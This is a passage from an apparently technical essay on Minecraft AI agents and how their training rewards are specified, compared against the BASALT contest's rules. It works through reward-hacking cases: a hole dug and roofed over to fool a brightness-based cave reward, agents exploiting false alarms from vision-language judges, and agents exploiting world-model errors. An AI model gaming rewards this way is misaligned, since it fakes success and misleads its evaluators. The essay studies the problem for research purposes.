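The agents couldn't learn everything they needed from reading the dragon's state, either. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The team didn't identify the problem and find a way to reach the crystals until about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after opening the portal to the End.

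Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, did the other run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played through ordinary computer control and didn't kill the dragon. The test lasted 141 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Astra had put its most valuable items in a chest when a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed where Astra would return after dying. Astra then spent several hours farming potatoes.

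Faldor and colleagues cite a run on 15 September in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon using 37 high-level tools. Tom's Hardware was therefore already out of date when it reported the next day that Astra had got further than any previous AI system.

The different endings may not be due to Mineflayer, because the two runs differ in almost everything else. They used different models from different companies. The Gemini agents worked as a team, so a death set them back less. When one of them drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender that the portal needed, another collected them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The team also played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. Their programs could react within a fraction of a second, while an agent working from screenshots has to wait for the model. Each result is also a single run, so a chance event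 such as a creeper attack can decide it.

LiveCraft's ten-hour task gives a fairer comparison because the same model plays in every setting, from the same start. GPT-6 Astra used its full ten hours in all three settings where the world paused between calls. It scored 15.8 by screen, 43.4 with Basic tools and 84.2 with Macro tools. Claude scored 40.8, 59.2 and 96.1 in the same settings, and its Macro tools run was the only run by any model to kill the dragon. Macro tools let an agent locate ore through rock, but they also include a ready-made function for shooting the dragon, so even these scores don't isolate the effect of hidden state.

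## Is the reward hard to specify, or only hard to compute from pixels?

Hidden game state could help with scoring an agent as well as with playing the game, because a program that reads every block and animal can check things that are hard to judge from a screenshot. BASALT's organisers picked tasks whose reward functions they expected to be hard to write, and also required entrants to compute any reward from what the agent sees. If an entrant's reward fails under those rules, the entrant may have failed to specify exactly what counts as a good pen or a good waterfall, or may have specified it well but failed to detect from an image whether the agent had achieved it. Only a failure to specify would support the claim that people can't easily write down what they want.

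Part of a task is hard only to detect from pixels if a short program could score it correctly given the full simulator state and a log of every change since the episode began. Any part that such a program could not score correctly is hard to specify.

### The four tasks with full game state

The difficulty in FindCave is mostly detecting whether the agent is in a cave. The 2022 contest ran on Minecraft 1.16.5, which fills the caves it generates with cave air, a block type that looks and behaves like ordinary air. Digging a tunnel leaves only ordinary air, so a program could check which kind surrounds the agent's head. It would need an exception for abandoned mineshafts, which also contain cave air. The 2021 contest used an older version with only one kind of air, so a program would have to compare the world with its original terrain.

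The full game state also distinguishes a cave from a dark night. The game stores a sky-light value from 0 to 15 for each position. Open ground stays at 15 at night, even though the screen goes dark. Under a roof, the value falls by one for each block that daylight spreads sideways. Someone would still have to decide how far in counts as "inside", but any sensible threshold would match most judges' decisions.

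To check the animal pen, a program could start at one animal's position, mark every neighbouring position the animal could walk to, and repeat from each of those. Farm animals can climb one block but not a fence, which counts as one and a half blocks high. If the marked area stops growing while it is still small, the animal is shut in. The program could then count the animals inside, compare their species, look for a gate and measure the distance to the nearest house.

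Harm to the village is harder to specify. A program could compare the village before and after, but it couldn't penalise every changed block, because the instructions reprinted in BEDD let players reshape the ground around a house. It could check for the organisers' examples of harm, such as damaged farms and injured villagers. An agent that built its pen across the village's only path would pass those checks, but a judge might still call that harm.

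In the waterfall task, the log would show whether the agent poured the water, and the state would show whether the water falls and whether it is in view at the end. Neither contains a value for "beautiful" or "scenic". For the house, a program could check for walls, a roof, a door and the same blocks as neighbouring houses, but a plain cube of the right planks would pass. On BEDD's form, judges answer separately which player used the appropriate blocks and which house better matched the village's style, so the organisers evidently didn't think the right materials were enough to match the style.

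| Task | What full state could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Whether the agent is in a natural cave and whether it dug down to get there | How far in counts as "inside" |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Whether the fence is closed, has a gate, is near a house and holds two or more animals of one kind | Harm beyond the organisers' examples |
| MakeWaterfall | Whether the agent made a waterfall and ended with it in view | "Beautiful" and "scenic" |
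| BuildVillageHouse | Whether there is an enclosed building made of local materials, and whether the agent turned to show it | "In the style of the village", and harm |

The judges' form divides the tasks in much the same way. It has more factual questions about the pen than about any other task. For the house, it has one factual question, about harm, and seven comparisons, most of them about the building's quality.

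### An image-based cave reward and how to game it

As an illustration, suppose an entrant writes a reward for FindCave from the image alone. Caves are dark and mostly stone, and stone is grey. Let $b(o_t)$ be the average brightness of the image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let $g(o_t)$ be the share of pixels whose red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255, lie within 10 of one another, as they do in grey. When the agent presses ESC, it receives

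$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b(o_t) < 0.15 \text{ and } g(o_t) > 0.6, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent would earn this reward in many real caves, but it could also earn it on a grassy plain by digging three blocks straight down, which takes a few seconds by hand, and placing one of the dirt blocks over its head. The screen would then go almost black. All three colour values in a nearly black pixel are close to zero, so the pixel counts as grey and the agent gets the full reward.

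The entrant could exclude nearly black pixels, but the reward would reject many real caves, which are just as dark away from the entrance. Penalising the attack key would discourage digging, but it would also discourage cutting through leaves on the way to a cave. If the entrant had access to game state, the cave-air check would reject the hole immediately. The entrant knew what a cave was and only had trouble recognising one from pixels.

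A network trained on labelled images, such as the detectors that KAIROS and GoUp built, would recognise caves better than this formula, but it would still need labelled images for each new target. Several groups have instead tried to get rewards from models that already connect images with language.

### MineCLIP: reward from matching video to text

MineCLIP, the reward model that Fan and colleagues released with MineDojo, learned from 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and the words spoken over them. One network turns a text $G$ into a list of numbers and another does the same for a video $V$. The similarity of the two lists, $s(G, V)$, measures how well text and video match. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss for text $i$ has the standard form

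$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(G_i, V_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s(G_i, V_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. Training raises the similarity between a text and its own clip relative to the other clips in the batch.

To train an agent, researchers fix the text, for example "milk a cow", and compare it with the agent's latest 16 images. *RL-GPT* (2024), which combines reinforcement learning with programs written by a language model, turns the comparison into a reward by adding 31 other task descriptions. If $p$ is the probability that MineCLIP assigns to the right description out of the 32, the reward is

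$$r = \max\left(p - \tfrac{1}{32},\, 0\right).$$

A model that can't tell the tasks apart gives each a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, so the agent earns nothing. If the images clearly show a cow and $p$ rises to 0.5, the agent earns 0.47 on that step.

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with hand-written rewards computed from simulator state, and with a reward given only for success. The figures are success rates in percent for the stronger of their two main versions of MineCLIP:

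| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward from state | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

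The average is 37.2 percent with MineCLIP and 44.6 percent with the hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues call the two comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference. With only eight tasks and standard deviations that often exceed 30 points, the test could have missed a large difference. The MineCLIP agents in this table also received a success reward from simulator state, so the results don't show how well a reward computed from images alone would work.

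MineCLIP was the only reward in four other tasks: finding a Nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. No program scored these tasks from game state, so Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to decide whether the agent had succeeded. By that measure, agents succeeded in 33 to 98 percent of episodes. To check the measure, the researchers asked people to collect 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. MineCLIP's F1 score, which falls with both missed successes and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier, was at least 97 on every task.

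That is excellent agreement, but training can weaken it. Training on MineCLIP's score reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that produces images MineCLIP mistakes for a hole or a carpet. If an agent finds such images, MineCLIP will also count the episode as a success. People would have to judge the trained agents' attempts to rule this out.

Later work found that MineCLIP's reward gives an agent little guidance as it approaches a target. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) measured how closely the reward for hunting a cow correlates with the cow's size on the screen. The correlation was 0.62 for the released MineCLIP and 0.81 for CLIP4MC, a model trained to be more sensitive to size. The difference matters most when the cow is far away and each step towards it makes it only a few pixels larger.

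*RL-GPT* handles distance by measuring it inside the simulator. In its combat tasks, if $d_t$ is the distance to the target, the agent also receives

$$r_t = \max\left(\min_{t' < t} d_{t'} - d_t,\, 0\right),$$

which pays only when the agent gets closer than ever before, so walking back and forth earns nothing extra. For mining, the agent receives 2 points on every step that it stays within 1.5 blocks of the target. Taken alone, that reward favours an agent that stands beside the block and never breaks it. Both rewards would break BASALT's rule, because the distance comes from the simulator.

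Similarity scores also depend heavily on how the researcher words the task, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025). A designer who rewords a description until the agent behaves well is partly specifying the reward.

### Asking a model which image is better

A newer approach uses a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, gave pairs of images from the agent's own play to such a model and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained two networks on the answers. One scores each image, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the vision-language model in place of the human judge. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and predicts whether the agent has made progress.

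Let $p^+$ be the second network's probability that the current image is better, and $p^-$ its probability for the earlier image when it receives the two in reverse order. The progress reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48, \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a reward only if the network gives the same answer in both orders. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues averaged this reward with the image score.

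RingWorld, where the agent should keep moving clockwise around a loop, illustrates the need for a progress reward. No fixed score for each position can rise at every step, because the agent returns to where it started. A network that compares two positions can reward each clockwise step. But nothing in the formula prevents an agent from finding an unintended loop of images in which every step looks like progress, much as the CoastRunners boat kept scoring in its lagoon.

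On four Minecraft tasks, Chen and colleagues report these success rates:

| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, from game state | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Success only, from game state | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| MineCLIP | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Image scores from model preferences (RL-VLM-F) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
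| VLM-AR3L | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

VLM-AR3L roughly matches the hand-written rewards on two tasks, does worse on the spider task and does much better on milking. MineCLIP does far worse than in Fan and colleagues' experiments, partly because Chen and colleagues left out a step in which the agent imitates its own best attempts. Chen and colleagues tested each saved version of an agent in only five episodes for each of three training runs and reported the best version. Identifying that version requires a true success signal, which a BASALT entrant wouldn't have.

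Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied the labels, chose the right image in 76 to 82 percent of test pairs from the Minecraft tasks, where guessing would give 50 percent. MineCLIP was right in 39 to 56 percent. An agent can evidently learn from labels that are wrong about a fifth of the time, at least if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

The milking result also shows that a designer can know exactly what counts as success, read it from the game's memory and still write a poor reward for learning. All four tasks have clearly defined goals, so the experiment shows that a vision-language model can replace access to game state on such tasks, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what people find beautiful.

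### Vision-language models as judges

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing this. Its benchmark contains 3,452 Minecraft tasks, including building a waterfall and decorating a cave. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4o writes criteria for the task, then examines every thirtieth frame of a video. It grades the video on six qualities, such as task progress and creativity, using a five-point scale from very poor to excellent.

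Twenty expert players supplied human judgements for comparison. When they had picked a better video from a pair, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the automatic method picked the same one:

| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o with criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

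The paper's headline figure of 91.5 percent agreement is the average F1 score over the six qualities. The 84.0 in the table is for task progress, the quality closest to success.

Both figures exclude pairs that the players called a tie or equally bad. BASALT's 2022 judges called many comparisons a draw, so a judge that works only on clear cases would have trouble ranking the contest's mediocre agents.

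Zheng and colleagues also compared grades for single videos. GPT-4o's grades correlated with people's at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, while the correlations between one person and another were 0.83 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and much of the difficulty in grading creativity is that people disagree about it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

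These results weaken the argument that BASALT's tasks can't be evaluated automatically. Shah and colleagues expected any measure other than human judgement to require some formal specification of the task. A vision-language model needs only the English description, because it has learned from people's writing and pictures roughly what they mean by "scenic". Like a reward model trained on human comparisons, it estimates how people use the word, without anyone having specified it.

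### Agents that exploit the judge

Zheng and colleagues' software also lets researchers train agents on the automatic grades. The judge's agreement with people on existing videos may then be a poor guide to its value as a reward, because training steers the agent towards the judge's mistakes. For example, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model to check at each step whether a simulated robot had finished assembling a nut. The model often marked the task complete too early, and an agent trained on its output collected a great deal of reward but never completed the task.

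False alarms are especially damaging when the agent is rewarded at every step. Suppose a model misclassifies 2 percent of ordinary images as successes. If it scores only final images, it correctly rejects 98 percent of failures. But if it scores every step, an agent that sees 3,600 images in an episode will trigger about 72 false alarms by chance, and it will learn through training to seek out more.

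The way a reward combines several judgements can create another loophole. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) criticises scoring systems in which a good visual score makes up for failing the task. Suppose a waterfall reward adds three marks, each between 0 and 1, for making a waterfall, the location and the picture. An agent that photographs a fine natural waterfall might get $0 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$, while one that makes a dull waterfall might get $1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6$. Multiplying the marks would fix this case, since the natural waterfall would then score zero. BEDD's form has a similar safeguard, an instruction for judges to answer "Draw" on location if neither player made a waterfall.

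*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies reward hacking in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Among other things, it measures the gap between the reward a model earns and its score on a more reliable check. This measure would also suit Minecraft, where researchers could use a vision-language reward to train an agent to find caves, and use cave air as the check.

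In the online discussion of BASALT in 2021, Shah argued that methods which learn from human feedback usually don't exploit glitches, because people don't give feedback that pushes the agent towards them. This protection depends on people seeing what the agent has started to do. VLM-AR3L keeps some of the protection by repeatedly collecting a vision-language model's preferences about the agent's latest images, but this works only if the model recognises that the agent is exploiting a glitch.

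### The 2021 debate about heuristics

A reader in that discussion suggested dividing BASALT's tasks into parts, some of which a program could check. Shah replied that the organisers wanted tasks with no automatic evaluation. He conceded that they could have scored tasks from internal state, but said they had considered this and hadn't come up with tasks they liked as much. Yet a program with access to the state could check nearly all of FindCave and most of the animal pen task, so the organisers partly ended up with tasks that can be evaluated automatically.

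The critic who thought hand-written solutions might work on MakeWaterfall was mainly worried about what success there would prove. If the task had been to follow any instruction in plain language, the critic wouldn't have minded the loose rules, because nobody can write a script for every instruction. Another reader defended the rules, saying researchers need easier steps before they can build a system that learns an unknown task from demonstrations alone. The critic thought existing techniques could already make a start on such a system.

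Shah stood by his view that designers know their task in advance, and that good heuristics would take longer to write than a system that learns. The contest results support him only in part. GoUp's scripts fell well short of human players, as he predicted. But for houses, at least, learning has not been the easier approach, since GoUp's scripts usually built one and Ryu and colleagues' learning system, four years later, built none.

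A commenter also objected that specifying a reward for one task is a separate problem from specifying one for a very general AI, and added that a reward function that works 99.9 percent of the time can still be exploited when it fails. Shah answered that rewards are hard to specify for particular tasks too. He said that if people could build a separate system for every task, and only very general systems were dangerous, he would argue strongly for never building the general ones. The critic of the loose rules replied that one of the necessary tasks might be protecting humanity from badly designed AI, and that this task is already very general.

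An example from Shah and colleagues' proposal shows why generality makes specification harder. Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out before buying. A programmer could write a rule about rent, but couldn't list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate. Harm to the village poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because anything the agent does on the way to its goal might count as harm. The cave task has much less of this problem, so a good reward for finding caves would be little evidence of how hard it is to specify goals for a general assistant.

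### What can the contests show?

Shah presented the freedom to write a reward function as one of BASALT's advantages over Atari, where researchers have to forbid it. But none of the leading entries in either year trained an agent on a hand-written reward for the task, so the contests give hardly any direct evidence that people try to write such rewards and fail. Teams may have expected such rewards to fail, or they may have avoided reinforcement learning because the compute limits allowed so little of it.

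The results include signs of both difficulties. GoUp's apparent trouble recognising caves was a detection problem. Its poor waterfall pictures fit the idea that taste is hard to specify, though the team may have spent its time getting the water to flow.

An experiment on the animal pen task could test whether the reward is hard to specify or only hard to compute from pixels. Researchers would train one agent on a reward computed from full game state and another on a reward computed from images, and have people judge both. If the first agent did nearly as well as human players and the second did badly, computing the reward from images would be the main obstacle. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) already train a Minecraft agent the first way in *GROW*, though on tasks such as crafting a furnace. The agent sees only images, while a program that reads the game state checks whether it has succeeded.

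Researchers could run an easier test on judgements that BEDD already contains. They could take the pairs in which both players passed every factual question, then measure how often judges still preferred one player and whether those preferences matched the judges' answers about location, style or the picture. If such preferences were common in the house task and rare in the pen task, that would show that the house task leaves more to taste.

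## Where have later Minecraft agents got their reward?

Like GROW, several of the best-known Minecraft agents since 2022 take only images as input and get rewards that depend on the game's state. They would meet BASALT's conditions while playing but not its rule on training, because they learned from the game's own record of items collected or monsters killed.

In BEDD, Milani and colleagues objected to agents built to obtain diamonds that relied on full game state, redesigned actions or a simplified game. These three points are a good standard for comparing later agents, but BASALT's rule also makes the source of their reward relevant.

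### VPT: working out which keys the players pressed

Online videos of Minecraft show what players saw but not which keys they pressed, so an agent can't learn from them directly by behavioural cloning. For VPT, Baker and colleagues trained a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, to fill in the missing actions. It estimates

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T),$$

where $o_T$ is the last image in the clip. The network can therefore use images from after the action as well as before it. If the inventory screen appears in the next image, the player has probably just pressed E. Behavioural cloning, which has only the earlier images to go on, is much harder.

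The inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of contractors' play, recorded along with their key presses and mouse movements. On recordings it hadn't seen, it predicted 90.6 percent of key presses correctly and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in mouse movements. Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept about 70,000, dropping segments that showed the player's face or a channel logo, or that came from other game modes. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video with actions, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to imitate them. Training that network took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

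The cloned agent could chop trees, swim and climb, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on about 420 hours of people building simple houses, it also made wooden and stone tools. Up to this point, training had used no reward and nothing from inside the game except the contractors' recorded actions. This training would comply with BASALT's state-extraction rule, but it used far more data than the contest allows.

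VPT reached diamonds only after reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and rewarded it for each useful item along the way. They estimated how many of each item a person would collect, and divided a base value $b$ by that quantity $q$:

$$\text{reward per item} = \frac{b}{q}.$$

The base value is 1 for wooden and stone items, 2 for coal and torches, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. For example, the agent earns 1/20 of a point for each of its first 20 planks and 4/3 points for each of its first three pieces of iron ore. Collecting the full quantity of everything that comes before diamonds earns 24 points. Each diamond then adds 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe adds 8, without limit.

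Even this reward could mislead the agent. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, the agent can earn points for cobblestone most quickly by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a crafting table to make its next tool, the stone pickaxe, so digging down makes the next reward harder to reach.

An agent that started with random weights earned almost no reward. A second agent, which started from a VPT model further trained to imitate videos of the early game, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. People with the same goal and time limit did so 57, 15 and 12 percent of the time, respectively. The second agent needed roughly 200,000 hours of play to reach these rates, well over a thousand times what the Diamond contest allowed.

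Cloning also helped in a less obvious way. The cloned model had seen players smelt iron, but the agent couldn't earn a reward for smelting until it had learned all the earlier steps. Without a safeguard, training overwrote the unrewarded skills, and the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy $\pi_{\text{pt}}$:

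$$L = \rho \, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta).$$

KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05 percent per round. After 4,000 rounds it has fallen to about 0.03, which leaves the agent much freer to pursue the reward.

The game software that Baker and colleagues used returns the inventory's contents, which they recorded but didn't show to the network. The item rewards most likely came from this record. If so, they would break the rule under BASALT's 2022 interface, which returned only the image. The 2021 interface returned inventory counts, so an entrant that year could have written much the same reward without breaking the rule.

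### DreamerV3: practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3 found diamonds without any recordings of human play. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), describes it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, including the reward. Training alternates between playing the real game, which supplies new data for the world model, and practising on the model's predictions. If the agent has once turned a log into planks and earned a point, the world model can generate many imagined situations in which the agent holds a log, and the agent can practise making planks there without more game time. DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of real play, which is less than a hundredth of what VPT's reinforcement learning used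 but more than 12 times what the Diamond contest allowed.

"From scratch" means that the agent had no demonstrations, but people still told it what to aim for. In each episode, it earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in the Diamond contest's chain. Without demonstrations, an agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had almost no chance of finding one.

DreamerV3 also played an easier version of the game than VPT did. It received inventory counts as well as a 64 by 64 image, and it could craft an item with one ready-made action, while VPT had to open a menu and move items with the mouse. Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, so the agent didn't have to hold attack for 60 ticks to get a log. The inventory counts and crafting actions were part of the MineRL contest's interface, so Diamond entrants had them too before the organisers disguised the labels.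 The faster block breaking is the kind of simplification Milani and colleagues meant.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) dropped those advantages in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, sees a 640 by 360 image and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. It never plays the real game during training. They chose this restriction with robots in mind, since a partly trained robot can be dangerous to run.

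Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings that Baker and colleagues released. Its world model first learned to predict the video. The same network then learned to imitate the contractors and to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, where training made its actions more likely when they led to more predicted reward than expected.

The recordings include a log of game events, such as the player mining a block or crafting an item. Hafner and colleagues used these events to define 20 small tasks, including mining a log, placing a crafting table and using a stone pickaxe. For each task, they labelled the moment of success with a reward of 1 and every other moment with 0. Part of the network, the reward head, learned to predict these labels from the video and the task. During practice, the agent's reward came from the reward head's predictions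 about imagined video, with no game running, although the labels used to train the reward head came from the game's memory.

Practice also discounts later rewards. A reward $k$ steps away counts for only $0.997^k$ of its value, which is 55 percent after ten seconds and less than 3 percent after a minute. A diamond 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing to an agent in front of its first tree, so the agent needs nearer goals. At test time, it follows a hand-written list of 25 instructions that starts with mining ten logs, making 20 planks, crafting a table and placing it, and ends with mining diamonds. In the Diamond contest's research track, such a list would have counted as a hard-coded meta-controller.

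Hafner and colleagues tested several versions of the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes each. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, cloning without instructions | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, cloning with instructions | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
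| Dreamer 4, cloning with instructions, then practice | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows compare the same agent with and without training on a learned reward, a comparison that neither BASALT retrospective reports. Training on the reward made little difference to the success rate for the stone pickaxe but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. The agent trained on the reward also obtained a diamond in seven episodes, while the cloned agent never did. The instructions made an even larger difference, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1 to 16.9 percent. Much of the agent's progress therefore depended on a person who knew the recipes and wrote them down in order.

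Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found, but VPT trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering. Compared with those 70,000 hours, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data.

An agent that practises in a world model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that iron appears whenever the agent opens a furnace, the agent will learn to open furnaces. Such errors are plausible in Dreamer 4, whose world model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes the items in the inventory. To guard against them, Hafner and colleagues didn't train the world model's video predictions on the extra examples of success that they used for imitation, because the model would then have predicted success too often. They also penalised the agent for straying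 from the cloned policy, as Baker and colleagues had done.

Dreamer 4's reward probably wouldn't pass BASALT's training rule, because the event log is simulator state. But people could label the videos instead, since the reward head needs only video and labels. Watching all 2,541 hours once at normal speed would cost about $51,000 at the $20 an hour that BEDD's contractors earned. That would have been too much for a contest entrant, but a large laboratory could afford it; Baker and colleagues spent about $160,000 on contractors over the whole VPT project.

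### Vision-language-action models

Many agents from 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models that researchers have trained to output actions. One such agent can attempt hundreds of tasks, because a person tells it in words what to do.

Wu and colleagues built GROW on a seven-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate segments of the VPT recordings, and they used the recorded state to label each segment with an instruction. If iron ore appeared in the player's inventory, for example, they labelled the preceding actions "mine iron ore". The labelled demonstrations therefore depended on hidden state before reinforcement learning began.

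Wu and colleagues then chose eight tasks for reinforcement learning: mining two kinds of block, crafting or smelting four items, and killing two kinds of monster. A checker watched the game for changes in the inventory and for the deaths of creatures. An attempt earned $R = 1$ if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Each decision then received a share of the result according to how close it came to the end:

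$$r_t = \gamma^{H-t} R,$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions in the attempt. Training compared these rewards across a group of eight attempts at the same task and made the decisions with above-average rewards more likely.

The choice of $\gamma$ affects which decisions training reinforces. Suppose each of eight attempts takes 200 decisions and four attempts succeed. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the average reward per decision is 0.32. The first decision in a successful attempt gets 0.37, which is above the average, so training reinforces it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average is 0.025, and any decision more than 35 steps before the end gets less than that, so training would discourage the early steps of successful attempts. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.995 to 0.9 cut success on crafting and smelting from 68.4 to 34.9 percent.

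| GROW's success rate | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, trained tasks | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| Crafting and smelting, trained tasks | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| Combat, trained tasks | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| Mining, other tasks | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting, other tasks | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Combat, other tasks | 19.8% | 47.5% |

Rewards on eight tasks improved the agent on hundreds of others, most of all in crafting. This is encouraging for the use of human judgement, because people might need to judge only a few tasks. But the other tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Learning to find the furnace recipe in a menu helps an agent find the cake recipe, though neither task teaches it to frame a picture of a waterfall.

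The checker would break BASALT's rule under either year's interface, because neither interface provided data on creature deaths. For crafting, the violation is mostly for convenience, since the finished item appears on the screen and people could label enough images to train a detector. Wu and colleagues don't report trying this, so their results don't show how much an imperfect detector would reduce the agent's performance.

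CrossHA, the agent in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), differs from GROW mainly in how it acts. At each step, it chooses whether to press keys, give a general movement command or point at an object in the image. Other software turns the broader commands into key presses. When hunting a sheep, the agent mostly uses movement commands to search, then points at the sheep to keep aiming at it.

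CrossHA learned from two rewards. In the first stage, it predicted a single action and earned 1 if that action, once translated into key presses, matched what a recorded player had done. This reward needs only demonstrations, so it would pass BASALT's rule. In the next stage, the agent attempted 30 whole tasks and trained to maximise

$$R - \lambda \ell,$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell$ is the amount of text the model generated, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that text. The second term favours short commands when they work as well as long ones. He and colleagues don't explain how their software detected success, so it's unclear whether this stage would pass. The tasks were mining, crafting and killing, as in GROW, and a program that reads the game could check all of them.

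On tasks outside its training set, CrossHA succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. A version that could only press keys, also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 42.4 percent. This comparison is fair by BEDD's standard because readers can see roughly how much the redesigned actions contribute to the score. The combat results are harder to trust. He and colleagues report a success rate of 45.1 percent over all combat tasks, but 52.1 percent on the ten they trained on and 28.4 percent on the rest. Those figures are consistent only if the benchmark has about four other combat tasks, which is implausible for a benchmark of more than 800 tasks in three categories.

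### Knowing when a task is finished

Agents that follow a list of instructions also need a signal for when to move on to the next one. If a program reads the inventory and switches the instruction when the agent has ten logs, the program is using hidden state to guide the agent during play, even though the agent sees only images.

Sano and Itoga (2026), in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)*, trained an agent to make this decision from what it sees. Someone, or some program, first marks the moment $t^*$ at which each training example succeeds. The agent then learns to predict where it is in relation to that moment: before it, at it or after it, within a window of one second on either side. At each tick, a fixed formula turns the predictions into a score,

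$$s_t = \sum_y w_y \, p_t(y),$$

where $p_t(y)$ is the probability of position $y$ and the weight $w_y$ falls from 20 at the moment of success to 0 at the edge of the window. When the total over the last few ticks passes a threshold, the agent moves on to the next instruction. Sano and Itoga set one threshold for all tasks, because nobody could tune a separate one for every instruction a user might give.

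The training labels can come either from people or from a program that reads the game's state. BASALT's rule would allow labels from people but forbid those from the program, as with labelled images.

The demonstrations for BASALT's own tasks already contain such labels, because the players pressed ESC when they thought they had finished. An entrant could use those key presses, within the rules, to teach an agent to recognise completion, and the method might help with cloned agents' failure to press ESC, which is a rare action. But it would need some adapting, because BEDD's recordings stop at the key press and so contain no examples of what comes after success.

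### The agents compared

The last column applies BASALT's 2022 training rule.

| Agent | What it observes | How it acts | Source of the training signal | Would the source pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Players' actions; no reward | Yes |
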